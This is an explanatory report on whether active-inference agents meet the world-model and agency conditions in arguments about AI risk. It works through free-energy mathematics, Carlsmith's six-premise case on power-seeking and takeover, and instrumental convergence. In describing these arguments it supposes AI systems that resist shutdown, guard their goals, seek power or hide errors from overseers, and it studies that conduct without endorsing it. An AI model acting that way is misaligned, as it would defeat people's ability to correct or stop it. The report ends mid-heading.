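# Whether active-inference agents have world models and agency in the sense that matters for AI risk

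## What an active-inference agent is

Active inference is a theory that perception and action both serve to keep what an organism senses close to the predictions or preferences encoded in its internal model of the world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues at University College London developed it over the past two decades as an account of the brain, and engineers have since turned its equations into a method for building artificial agents.

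The literature on active inference describes agents in terms of models, beliefs, preferences and plans. Arguments that advanced AI could become dangerous use the same terms for systems that model their surroundings well enough to steer them towards a goal. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field, presents active inference and expected-utility theory as two starting points for defining an agent's goals and beliefs. Whether the shared terms mean the same things in both literatures depends on what the equations do and what kind of system they are applied to.

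### From Helmholtz to Friston

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, described perception as unconscious inference. Light reaching the eye is ambiguous, and the brain has to work out what probably caused it. Twentieth-century psychologists recast this as a kind of hypothesis testing. Predictive coding then added a mechanism, in which the brain sends predictions down towards the senses, compares them with what arrives, and uses the errors to correct its expectations. Researchers applied this scheme to the retina and later to the cortex. Predictive processing is the wider family of theories on which a mind works by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors.

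Friston came to active inference from brain imaging. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, an editorial for his 65th birthday, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) recount how he first devised statistical methods for analysing brain scans, including a way of fitting models of neural activity by minimising a quantity called free energy. The same mathematics then became the basis for a hypothesis that brains themselves minimise free energy when they perceive. The hypothesis was later extended to movement, because free energy falls both when beliefs change to fit the senses and when action changes what the senses receive to fit the beliefs. On this view, a motor command is a prediction of the sensations about to come from the limbs, and reflexes make the prediction come true. Planning needed a further quantity, because free energy depends on observations and a planner has not yet made the observations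 its plans would lead to.

### A principle, a theory of brains and a design

The name "active inference" now refers to a principle about physical systems, a theory of brains and a design for AI. People often support claims about one with arguments or evidence for another, so it helps to distinguish them.

According to the free energy principle, any system that keeps its form and its boundary over time can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reach this principle by asking "if things exist, what must they do?" instead of the biologists' question of what things must do in order to exist.

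The derivation depends on three assumptions, which *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) sets out for engineers. First, the system and its surroundings change by a regular flow plus random noise. Second, the probability of finding them in any particular condition stays constant over the period of interest, even though energy keeps passing through. Third, a Markov blanket separates inside from outside. This is a set of sensory and active variables; given their values, the inside and outside are statistically independent. For a bacterium, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) treats the cell membrane as sensory and the filaments of the cell's skeleton as active.

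Write $\alpha$ for the internal and active variables together, $y$ for the sensory ones, and $p$ for the constant long-run probability density. Apart from a circulating motion that leaves the probabilities unchanged, the average flow then obeys

$$\dot{\alpha} \propto -\nabla_{\alpha}\left[-\ln p(\alpha, y)\right],$$

where $\dot{\alpha}$ is the rate of change of $\alpha$ and $\nabla_\alpha$ is the slope with respect to it. The quantity in brackets, the negative logarithm of a probability, is surprise in the technical sense, which implies no feeling of surprise. A system that persists therefore tends to move back towards its usual conditions whenever noise pushes it away.

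So far this is physics, and belief enters only when someone interprets the internal variables as the parameters of a probability distribution over external ones. Friston and colleagues stipulate that distribution, and de Vries grants that the dynamics do not force this interpretation and that more than one mapping would work. Philosophers also dispute whether Markov blankets are boundaries in nature or only in the modeller's diagram. Under this interpretation, the same motion counts as approximate inference about the outside world. Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and compare it with the principle of least action in physics. No experiment could refute it as mathematics, but a specific model of a particular organism makes predictions that can fail.

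The theory of brains is one such refutable proposal. Da Costa and colleagues call it a process theory, a hypothesis about which computations neurons carry out. In their version, the average firing rate of a population of neurons encodes the probability of some state of the world, and the population's membrane potential changes in the direction that reduces free energy. Recordings from neurons could count against this theory without counting against the free energy principle.

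To build an active-inference agent, a programmer writes a model, an inference routine and a rule for scoring plans, then runs them. One can motivate this design from the physics just described, but de Vries starts from probability theory and arrives at the same program. The software would run the same way even if the free energy principle turned out to be empty. Likewise, a successful robot built this way would not show that bacteria have beliefs.

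Assessing risk therefore requires distinguishing built active-inference agents from described systems. A built agent is a program that stores a generative model and computes expected free energy to choose its actions. An engineer can read the numbers it stores. As de Vries observes, the mapping from a built agent's internal variables to beliefs is a design decision, so there is a fact about which belief a given number stands for. A described system is anything to which the free energy principle applies, such as the bacterium, whether or not it stores a model or computes anything.

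### The parts of a built agent

The simplest active-inference agents that have been built operate in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step, the world is in a state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives a noisy observation of that state and takes an action that affects which state comes next. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still uses this framework and specifies the model as a set of numerical arrays.

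| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $s_t$, $o_t$, $a_t$ | the hidden state, the observation and the action at step $t$ |
| $P(s_1)$ | the probability of each possible starting state |
| $P(o \mid s)$ | the likelihood table: how probable each observation is in each state |
| $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | the transition table: how probable each next state $s'$ is, given the present state and action |
| $g(o)$ | the preferred distribution: a probability for each observation, higher for those the agent is to bring about |
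| $q(s)$ | the agent's current belief: a probability for each hidden state |
| $\pi$ | a policy, here a sequence of future actions |

Multiplying the entries for the starting state, the likelihoods and the transitions gives the generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states and the observations they cause:

$$P(o_{1:t}, s_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t-1}) = P(s_1)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t}P(o_\tau \mid s_\tau)\prod_{\tau=2}^{t}P(s_\tau \mid s_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1}).$$

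The subscript $1{:}t$ means "from step 1 to step $t$", and $\tau$ runs over those steps. The transition table contains the agent's model of the effects of its actions.

The agent's model may be wrong. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as its destination, so it drops the pizza in traffic. Da Costa and colleagues add that the model's hidden states may not correspond to anything in the outside world. They use "beliefs" to mean only probability distributions, not beliefs in the everyday sense.

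**Updating the belief.** When a step passes, the agent first pushes its old belief through the transition table to get a predicted belief,

$$\bar{q}_t(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, q_{t-1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ now ranges over the previous states. Then the observation arrives. Bayes's rule gives the ideal correction, but it requires a sum over every possible state, and for large models that is hopeless. In an illustration from de Vries, 80 unknown quantities with ten possible values each already produce $10^{80}$ terms.

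The agent therefore searches within some manageable family of distributions for the belief $q$ with the lowest variational free energy,

$$F(q, o) = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{P(o,s)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\right] - \ln P(o).$$

Here $P(o,s) = P(o \mid s)\,\bar{q}_t(s)$ combines the likelihood with the predicted belief, and $P(o)$, its sum over states, is the probability the agent assigned to the observation before receiving it. $P(s \mid o)$ is the exact Bayesian posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p] = \sum q\ln(q/p)$, measures how poorly $p$ approximates $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. So $F$ cannot fall below the surprise $-\ln P(o)$, and lowering $F$ brings the belief closer to the posterior. The first expression for $F$ needs only the product of the two tables, which is why the method is computationally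 tractable.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and a sensor reads "warm" in 90 percent of warm rooms and 20 percent of cold ones. The agent therefore gives a "warm" reading a probability of 0.55, and when it gets one, the surprise is 0.598 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats). If the agent still believes the room is equally likely to be warm or cold, its free energy is 0.857 nats. Raising its probability of "warm" to 82 percent lowers the free energy to 0.598 nats, which is the minimum because 82 percent is the probability given by Bayes' rule.

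For each policy, the agent runs the model forward over the planning horizon (the number of future steps it considers) and gives the result a score $G(\pi)$, called the expected free energy. The number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon, so four possible actions at each of ten steps give more than a million policies. To reduce the computation, programs search the tree of possibilities selectively or abandon a policy once its score is clearly worse than the best so far.

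**Acting.** The scores become probabilities through

$$Q(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}},$$

where the sum runs over all candidate policies $\pi'$ and the number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent favours the best one. In the version by Da Costa and colleagues, the agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with each action, carries out the action with the highest total, receives the next observation, and starts again.

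Many agents also learn by counting how often each observation accompanies each inferred state, and they gradually update the likelihood table from these counts. Preferences may be fixed instead. Da Costa and colleagues treat an organism's basic preferences, such as for a body temperature near 37°C, as parts of the model that experience cannot revise.

### Expected free energy in its two forms

For a single future step, let $Q(s \mid \pi)$ be the distribution over states that the model predicts under policy $\pi$. The predicted distribution over observations is then $Q(o \mid \pi) = \sum_s P(o \mid s)\,Q(s \mid \pi)$. The expected free energy is

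$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\left[-\ln g(o)\right]}_{\text{expected surprise}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\right]}_{\text{expected information gain}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the distribution in its subscript, and $Q(s \mid o,\pi)$ is the belief the agent would hold after seeing $o$. For a longer policy the agent adds up the steps. Low scores are good, so the agent favours policies that lead to preferred observations and policies that teach it something about the hidden state.

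The surprise in this formula is relative to the preferred distribution $g$, which need not match what the agent predicts. An agent that minimised surprise relative to its own predictions should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it would be unexpected. This is an old objection to the theory, and Levine gives the standard answer that the preferred distribution and the information term together defeat it. An agent whose $g$ is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C gives a cold, dark room a bad score, however predictable the room is.

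The other common form of the score reads

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,g(o)\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,\mathrm{H}\left[P(o \mid s)\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Entropy, $\mathrm{H}[P] = -\sum P\ln P$, is the average surprise of a distribution $P$ under itself. Risk is the gap between predicted and preferred observations. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would remain even if the state were known. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) ties ambiguity to partial observability, because the term disappears when the agent sees the state directly, leaving only risk.

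The proof that the two forms agree takes three lines, and Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, spell it out. By Bayes's rule, $Q(s \mid o,\pi)/Q(s \mid \pi) = P(o \mid s)/Q(o \mid \pi)$. Putting the right-hand side into the information gain turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o \mid s) - \ln Q(o \mid \pi)\right] = \mathrm{H}\left[Q(o \mid \pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,\mathrm{H}\left[P(o \mid s)\right].$$

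Subtracting this from the expected surprise leaves $\mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(o \mid \pi) - \ln g(o)\right]$, which is the risk, plus the ambiguity.

Champion and colleagues count four formulations of expected free energy in use and find no agreed definition from which the others follow. The formulations differ mainly in whether preferences are over observations, as above, or over hidden states. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) uses risk over states, and subtracts a further term, novelty, for what the agent expects to learn about the tables themselves. When the preferences over observations are the ones implied by the preferences over states, the state version is never lower than the observation version. The choice between them can change behaviour, because an agent that scores states may prefer one of two states that produce identical observations,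 while an agent that scores observations has no reason to.

A designer also can't always translate a preference over observations into a preference over states. Champion and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports each of two states correctly 60 percent of the time, and an agent that prefers to see the first reading 80 percent of the time. Even if the agent were always in the first state, it would see that reading only 60 percent of the time, so no probabilities for the two states can produce the preferred readings. Solving for them anyway gives values of 2 and −1.

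### Two actions, worked through

Suppose a hidden state has two equally likely values and the agent must choose between actions A and B. Action A reveals the state through one of two observations, each with preferred probability 0.2. Action B yields one of two other observations at random, each with preferred probability 0.3, and neither gives information about the state.

| | Action A | Action B |
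|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | $-\ln 0.2 = 1.609$ | $-\ln 0.3 = 1.204$ |
| Information gain | $\ln 2 = 0.693$ | $0$ |
| **Expected free energy (nats)** | **0.916** | **1.204** |
| Risk | $\ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916$ | $\ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.511$ |
| Ambiguity | $0$ | $\ln 2 = 0.693$ |

Both ways of doing the sum give the same totals. The agent picks A, although A's outcomes are less preferred, because learning the hidden state is worth 0.693 nats and B's better outcomes are worth only 0.405. If the agent samples its action from $Q(\pi)$ instead of taking the most probable one, it chooses A 57 percent of the time with $\gamma = 1$ and about 95 percent of the time with $\gamma = 10$.

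If A's observation matched the true state less than about 92 percent of the time, the information gain would drop below 0.405 nats and the agent would pick B. The example also ends after one step, so the agent has no later decision in which to use what it learns.

### How this differs from a reward function

Reinforcement learning is the dominant way to train AI agents. A designer writes a function that gives each outcome a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. An active-inference agent has a preferred distribution instead of a reward.

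That swap alone changes little. Levine points out that setting a utility $u(o) = \ln g(o)$ turns the expected-surprise term into ordinary expected utility with its sign reversed. Conversely, the distribution proportional to $e^{u(o)}$ encodes any bounded utility over a finite set of observations. The remaining difference is the information term. An agent that maximises expected utility gives up immediate utility for information only when the information will improve a later choice, so it would take B in the example above. The active-inference agent values learning directly, one step ahead, which Levine describes as a substitute that takes less computation than planning how to use the information.

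A less obvious difference is that doubling $\ln g$ can change an active-inference agent's choice, whereas doubling every utility leaves an expected-utility maximiser's choices unchanged. In the example, doubling $\ln g$ means squaring the preferred probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one, which turns 0.2 and 0.3 into 0.154 and 0.346. Action A then scores 1.179 and B scores 1.061, so the agent switches to B. The preferred distribution therefore determines how much the agent values outcomes relative to information, as well as how it ranks outcomes, and whoever specifies the distribution has to get both right.

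De Vries counts it as an advantage that active inference needs no separately designed reward function, since rewards that produce good behaviour in every circumstance are notoriously hard to write. This advantage looks smaller because most of his own development assumes that a practitioner specifies the preference model $g$, although he describes its parameters as learned from experience. The logarithm of $g$ acts as a reward, so choosing $g$ badly amounts to choosing a reward badly. He also concedes that reinforcement learning can represent uncertainty and reward exploration, usually through added components. His stronger claim is that active inference covers all of these jobs with one objective. That is a real difference in architecture, though by his account developers have shown its practical benefits only in small experiments.

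One can infer very little from the label "active-inference agent" about how large an agent's model is or how far ahead it plans. The two-action chooser qualifies as a built active-inference agent with one two-valued hidden state and a horizon of a single step. The robot footballer that de Vries sketches would also qualify, with beliefs about the ball's path and the opposing players' intentions. The bacterium falls under the free energy principle whether or not anything in the cell works as a table of probabilities. Knowing only that a system "does active inference" is therefore not enough to tell whether it has a world model or pursues anything.

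## What arguments about AI risk require of a system

For arguments about AI risk to apply to a system, it must have more than a model and a preference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what else is required in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He examines the worry that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems, leading to existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A system's behaviour is misaligned, in his sense, when it goes against its designers' intentions because of a problem with its objectives. Misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than an AI trader losing money by misjudging a share price, since the trader had the right objective.

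### The argument in six premises

Each premise assumes the ones before it, and Carlsmith sets 2070 as the date by which all of this happens.

| Premise | Does it need a world model? | Does it need agency? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. | Yes, one that covers power over people | Yes, the systems pursue objectives |
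| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Nothing further, since this is about people | Nothing further |
| 3. Building such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Yes, to recognise that power would help | Yes, because the fault lies in the objectives |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. | Yes, and the systems act on it | Yes |
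| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | Yes, and it has to hold up against human opposition | Yes |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | No, this is a judgement of value | No |

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 percent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

The rest of the argument is about systems that have the three properties in premise 1. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

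Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make plans that serve some objective, and carrying them out. The model must represent how actions cause outcomes, and the system must select actions whose outcomes score well on its criteria. By Carlsmith's standard, a system running any algorithm qualifies if it does something close enough to this for an observer to predict its behaviour on that basis. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a ball rolling downhill, although a physicist can describe the ball as minimising its potential energy. Likewise, fitting a description under the free energy principle is not enough for a system to qualify. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective.

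A planner has strategic awareness if its model also represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power in the real world. Such a planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans well but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

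Carlsmith does not assume that the system maximises expected utility or contains an explicit objective function. An active-inference agent is therefore not exempt from the argument just because its score rewards information as well as preferred outcomes.

### Why a planner might seek power

None of the three properties includes a desire for power. The argument derives it from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains this with a chess-playing robot. If the robot chooses actions for their effect on its chess, it will give a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will therefore try to stop anyone from switching it off. It will also guard its goal, because a future version with a different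 goal might neglect chess, and it will gather resources that help it play. To do any of this, the robot must be able to model the future effects of its actions to some degree.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) generalises the argument. It lists self-preservation, protection of one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources as means that would serve a wide range of final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake). It also proposes the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. For example, a very intelligent system's only final goal might be to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom notes that an agent has this reason to preserve itself only if its goal extends into the future, and that it may do better by changing its goals, for instance to convince potential partners that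 it will keep a bargain. More resources may also not be worth what it takes to get them.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that some systems could violate. He imagines an AI that manages the electricity supply of two towns and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of them. It might plan with an excellent model of the world and still never consider hacking into more computers, perhaps because training had discouraged such plans. That would be good for safety, but Carlsmith suspects it is hard to make a system keep ignoring something that its own model shows to be useful.

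Some critics point out that humans plan too, and most don't try to conquer anything. Carlsmith replies that people do seek power when it takes little effort: most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. His experimental evidence is weaker. When OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation, the agents learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, although the reward depended only on who could see whom. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning this involved.

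In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. An AI may have some reason to seek power and a stronger reason not to. He compares it to an employee who could steal 10 million dollars from her company, with even odds of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. For an agent that maximises expected value, seeking power is the better choice when

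$$p\,V_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,V_{\text{failure}} > V_{\text{comply}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and $V_{\text{success}}$ is the value of succeeding, including any dislike the agent has of the steps along the way. $V_{\text{failure}}$ is the value of trying and failing, and $V_{\text{comply}}$ is the value of the best option that doesn't involve the attempt. If success is worth 100, failure −100 and compliance 10, the agent makes the attempt only when $p$ is above 0.55.

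As $p$ approaches 1, the prospect of failure stops being a deterrent, and even a slight advantage from having power is enough to favour seeking it. Carlsmith therefore finds the argument simplest for a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and by many routes. For a weaker system, the argument depends on its particular options and motives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that both informal and formal versions of the case for shutdown resistance need substantial extra assumptions to support fears of existential catastrophe.

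### Five conditions

The five conditions below summarize what the arguments of Carlsmith, Bostrom and Omohundro require of the system itself. The list is this report's own, since the three do not share one.

1. **The system predicts the consequences of its own actions.** A forecast of tomorrow's weather is not enough, because nothing the forecaster does changes the weather.
2. **Its model covers itself, its overseers and its own situation.** Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, includes knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. The two-action chooser described earlier has no room in its model for an overseer.
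3. **It chooses actions by comparing predicted consequences with a goal.** The ability to plan is not enough, since a language model might be able to plan without its plans driving its output.
4. **The goal stays fixed when circumstances and means change.** A chess program may switch openings against a new opponent, but it still plays to win.
5. **Its planning horizon and competence are large enough to matter.** An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing from a break-in that would take an hour, however much the stolen computing power would help.

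Conditions 1 and 2 describe the world model, 3 and 4 describe agency, and 5 sets the scale of both.

The sources differ most over how fixed the goal must be. Hadshar describes systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, notes that he appeals to stable final goals when he answers critics of the orthogonality thesis. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that objectives stay constant across circumstances, though his 2025 essay does require the system to be coherent enough to carry out its chosen plan. The argument needs only this weaker stability, in which a goal lasts as long as the plan that serves it. The system doesn't have to defend the goal. Omohundro and Bostrom derive that behaviour from their arguments, so assuming it at the start would be circular.

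A system such as the electricity-grid AI could meet all five conditions and never seek power. The conditions leave out incentives, which depend on the system's particular goal and on what it could do without being stopped. In 2025, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of his own requirements for agency and motivation, but he was much less sure about the incentives.

### Agency without a mind, a conscience or a body

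Some philosophical definitions of agency require much more than these conditions. The extra requirement readers most often assume is consciousness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat. MuZero compares possible moves and picks those that lead towards a win, and we can fully explain its play without supposing that it feels anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise attributes agency to a chess program that reliably heads for checkmate, without assuming that it "wants" to win.

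Moral responsibility is also separate from agentic planning. Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as agentic planners. If one of them injures a pedestrian, it makes sense to blame the people who built or operated it, but not the car, which doesn't understand why injuring people is wrong.

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. A newborn baby has moral status but cannot plan. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) treats the well-being of AI systems and the danger they pose as separate quantities, and studies how improving one can worsen the other. Moral status and danger may still be linked because, as Carlsmith notes, planning and strategic awareness might go together with whatever makes a system deserve moral concern.

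In discussions of active inference, agency is most easily confused with biological autonomy, the capacity of a living thing to maintain itself and act on its own behalf. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe a sponge larva that swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef, although it cannot plan. They compare it with a robot vacuum cleaner, which is not alive but learns a map of the room and turns itself on to check for dust. They attribute a little agency to both, on a seven-dimensional scale.

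Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, bases agency on inner drives, with self-preservation among the most basic. Omohundro and Bostrom instead treat self-preservation as a conclusion that an agent could reach from almost any goal, including winning at chess. The free energy principle starts from the fact that some systems persist, which makes it easy to confuse the two ideas. A bacterium that keeps its membrane intact persists, but this doesn't show that it has compared a future in which it survives with one in which it doesn't.

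### Harm without agency

AI could do enormous damage without meeting the five conditions. When people misuse AI, they supply the goal and the plan. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did no planning of its own. Making AI more obedient may add to this danger. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* presents evidence that models built to be subordinate to human authorities are also easier to misuse.

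*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower route. As AI takes over human work and decisions, the economy, culture and government come to depend less on human participation, and so lose much of what kept them in line with human interests. This could happen without any AI having hostile goals or any single leap in capability. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests it might begin when teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people who work alone, even if the teams' output no longer reflects human values. It is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that people may struggle to regain their influence, or go without it for a long time, and still recover it eventually.

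These are good objections to the claim that all AI risk requires agency. The five conditions apply to only one route to harm, in which a system works to gain or keep power. Carlsmith focuses on that route because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not resist when people try to stop it. This reason is weaker for gradual disempowerment, because the people who would have to intervene may already have lost the influence to do so.

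The engineer Eric Drexler also challenged the focus on agents, proposing in 2019 that advanced AI might consist of many narrow services, with no single system pursuing goals across all of them. Carlsmith accepts that much of the economy could develop this way and would find that reassuring. But he also imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with four programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four has the goal of making the company rich, but together they plan for it. A human who approves each plan would be a useful check, though competition may push companies to remove anyone who slows the process down. Each program could fail the conditions when tested separately, even if the assembled system meets them.

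## What counts as having a world model

Two of the five conditions concern a system's world model. The system has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and its model has to cover the system itself, its overseers and its situation. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what "world model" means, and AI researchers use the term for very different things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one.

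### Representing, forecasting and acting

Most uses of the term come down to one of three meanings.

| Meaning | What the system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State representation | An internal record of how things stand now | A network that tracks the pieces on a game board |
| Passive predictor | Probabilities for what comes next, $P(s' \mid s)$ | A weather forecast |
| Action-conditional model | Probabilities for what follows each possible action, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | A robot's estimate of where each motor command will take it |

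*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a well-known case of state representation, in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" as reinforcement learning does, to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities that an agent could plan with, so it doesn't count the Othello model's board representation as one.

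The surveys of 2026 lean towards this stricter usage. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, rank systems by what their models can do. A predictor forecasts one step ahead, with or without taking actions into account. A simulator chains such steps into long sequences, and its forecasts must change sensibly when the planned actions change. An evolver also revises its own model when its predictions keep failing. Chu and colleagues separate the model from whatever uses it, so a weather emulator can be a simulator even though it plans nothing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds that a video generator may produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it fails to track hidden states or the effects of interventions.

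A passive predictor is not enough for the first condition because it blends the effects of different actions. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the share of past occasions on which the system took action $a$ in state $s$. From records of states alone, the predictor can learn only the average

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Suppose a robot at a junction reaches its charger 20 percent of the time when it turns left and 90 percent of the time when it turns right. If it has turned left nine times out of ten, a passive predictor will forecast a 27 percent chance of reaching the charger. That forecast is good as long as the robot keeps turning left that often. But many other pairs of probabilities also average to 27 percent, so the forecast can't help the robot decide which way to turn.

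The condition about overseers also requires an action-conditional model. A state representation might record that an engineer is in the room, and a passive predictor might forecast that she will switch the system off at six. Neither is enough to predict what she would do if the system hid its errors or copied itself to another computer. Carlsmith's strategic awareness consists of such predictions.

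### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seems to guarantee that anything that copes well with its surroundings has a world model. Their paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the theorem did guarantee this, we could infer that an agent has a world model from how well it copes, with much less inspection. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, find that the theorem has influenced some of the literature on the free energy principle.

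In Conant and Ashby's setting, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) restates the theorem, any regulator that is as simple as possible among the best ones must be a homomorphic image of the system. This means that it always gives the same response to a given state, although several states may share a response. Choosing at random between responses never makes the outcome more predictable, so the simplest of the best regulators doesn't do it.

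This is a much weaker claim than the title. Virgo and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. The fixed function can also be a constant. A locked door keeps the contents of a room in place whatever happens in the corridor, so by this standard its single response makes it a model of the corridor. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a heater that held a room at exactly 60°C whatever the weather would score perfectly.

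For AI risk, the theorem's most important gap is that it does not address prediction. It links the system's present state to the regulator's present response, so it yields at best a coarse representation of that state. It also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) judges the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in practice, and Richens and colleagues do not consider a fixed response to each state meaningful evidence that an agent has a model.

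*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the strong reading, that a good regulator must contain a model. It credits a thermostat with a model of room temperature but denies that this makes the thermostat conscious. Virgo and colleagues obtain a broader theorem by redefining "model". In their version, an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, though these beliefs may be trivial.

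### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, require more of the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. Their agent has to do well across many altered versions of its environment. It observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. An experimenter can alter the environment by fixing a variable, shifting its value or hiding an observation, and can also pick among such alterations at random. The agent is told which alteration is in force and has to respond without retraining. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible response. An ordinary thermostat fails this sort of test, because if someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already cold.

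If the agent responds perfectly to every such alteration, then in almost all environments one can infer from its choices the full causal structure behind its utility, including which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$, one can still recover an approximate causal model, and for small $\delta$ the error grows in proportion to $\delta$.

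Suppose, in an example adapted from Levine, that treatment A cures only patients with a hidden gene variant and treatment B cures only those without it. A good doctor gives A when the variant is more likely than not. An experimenter wants to know what share $p$ of patients the doctor believes have the variant. She tells the doctor that someone has switched the variant on in a random fraction $\alpha$ of patients. The doctor should now put the chance that a patient has the variant at $\alpha + (1-\alpha)p$. If the doctor changes from B to A when $\alpha$ reaches 0.375, that chance must equal one half at that point, so $p = 0.2$. The proof repeats this step to recover every probability in the model.

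Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment variables its utility depends on, as when a program classifies an image. The recovered model therefore covers how the world works apart from the agent, and the theorem does not establish that the agent predicts the effects of its own actions. They expect the result to extend to agents that change their environment, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. They also acknowledge that competence under every local alteration is a demanding requirement, and that an agent robust to fewer alterations would reveal a less complete model.

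### Agents that pursue many goals

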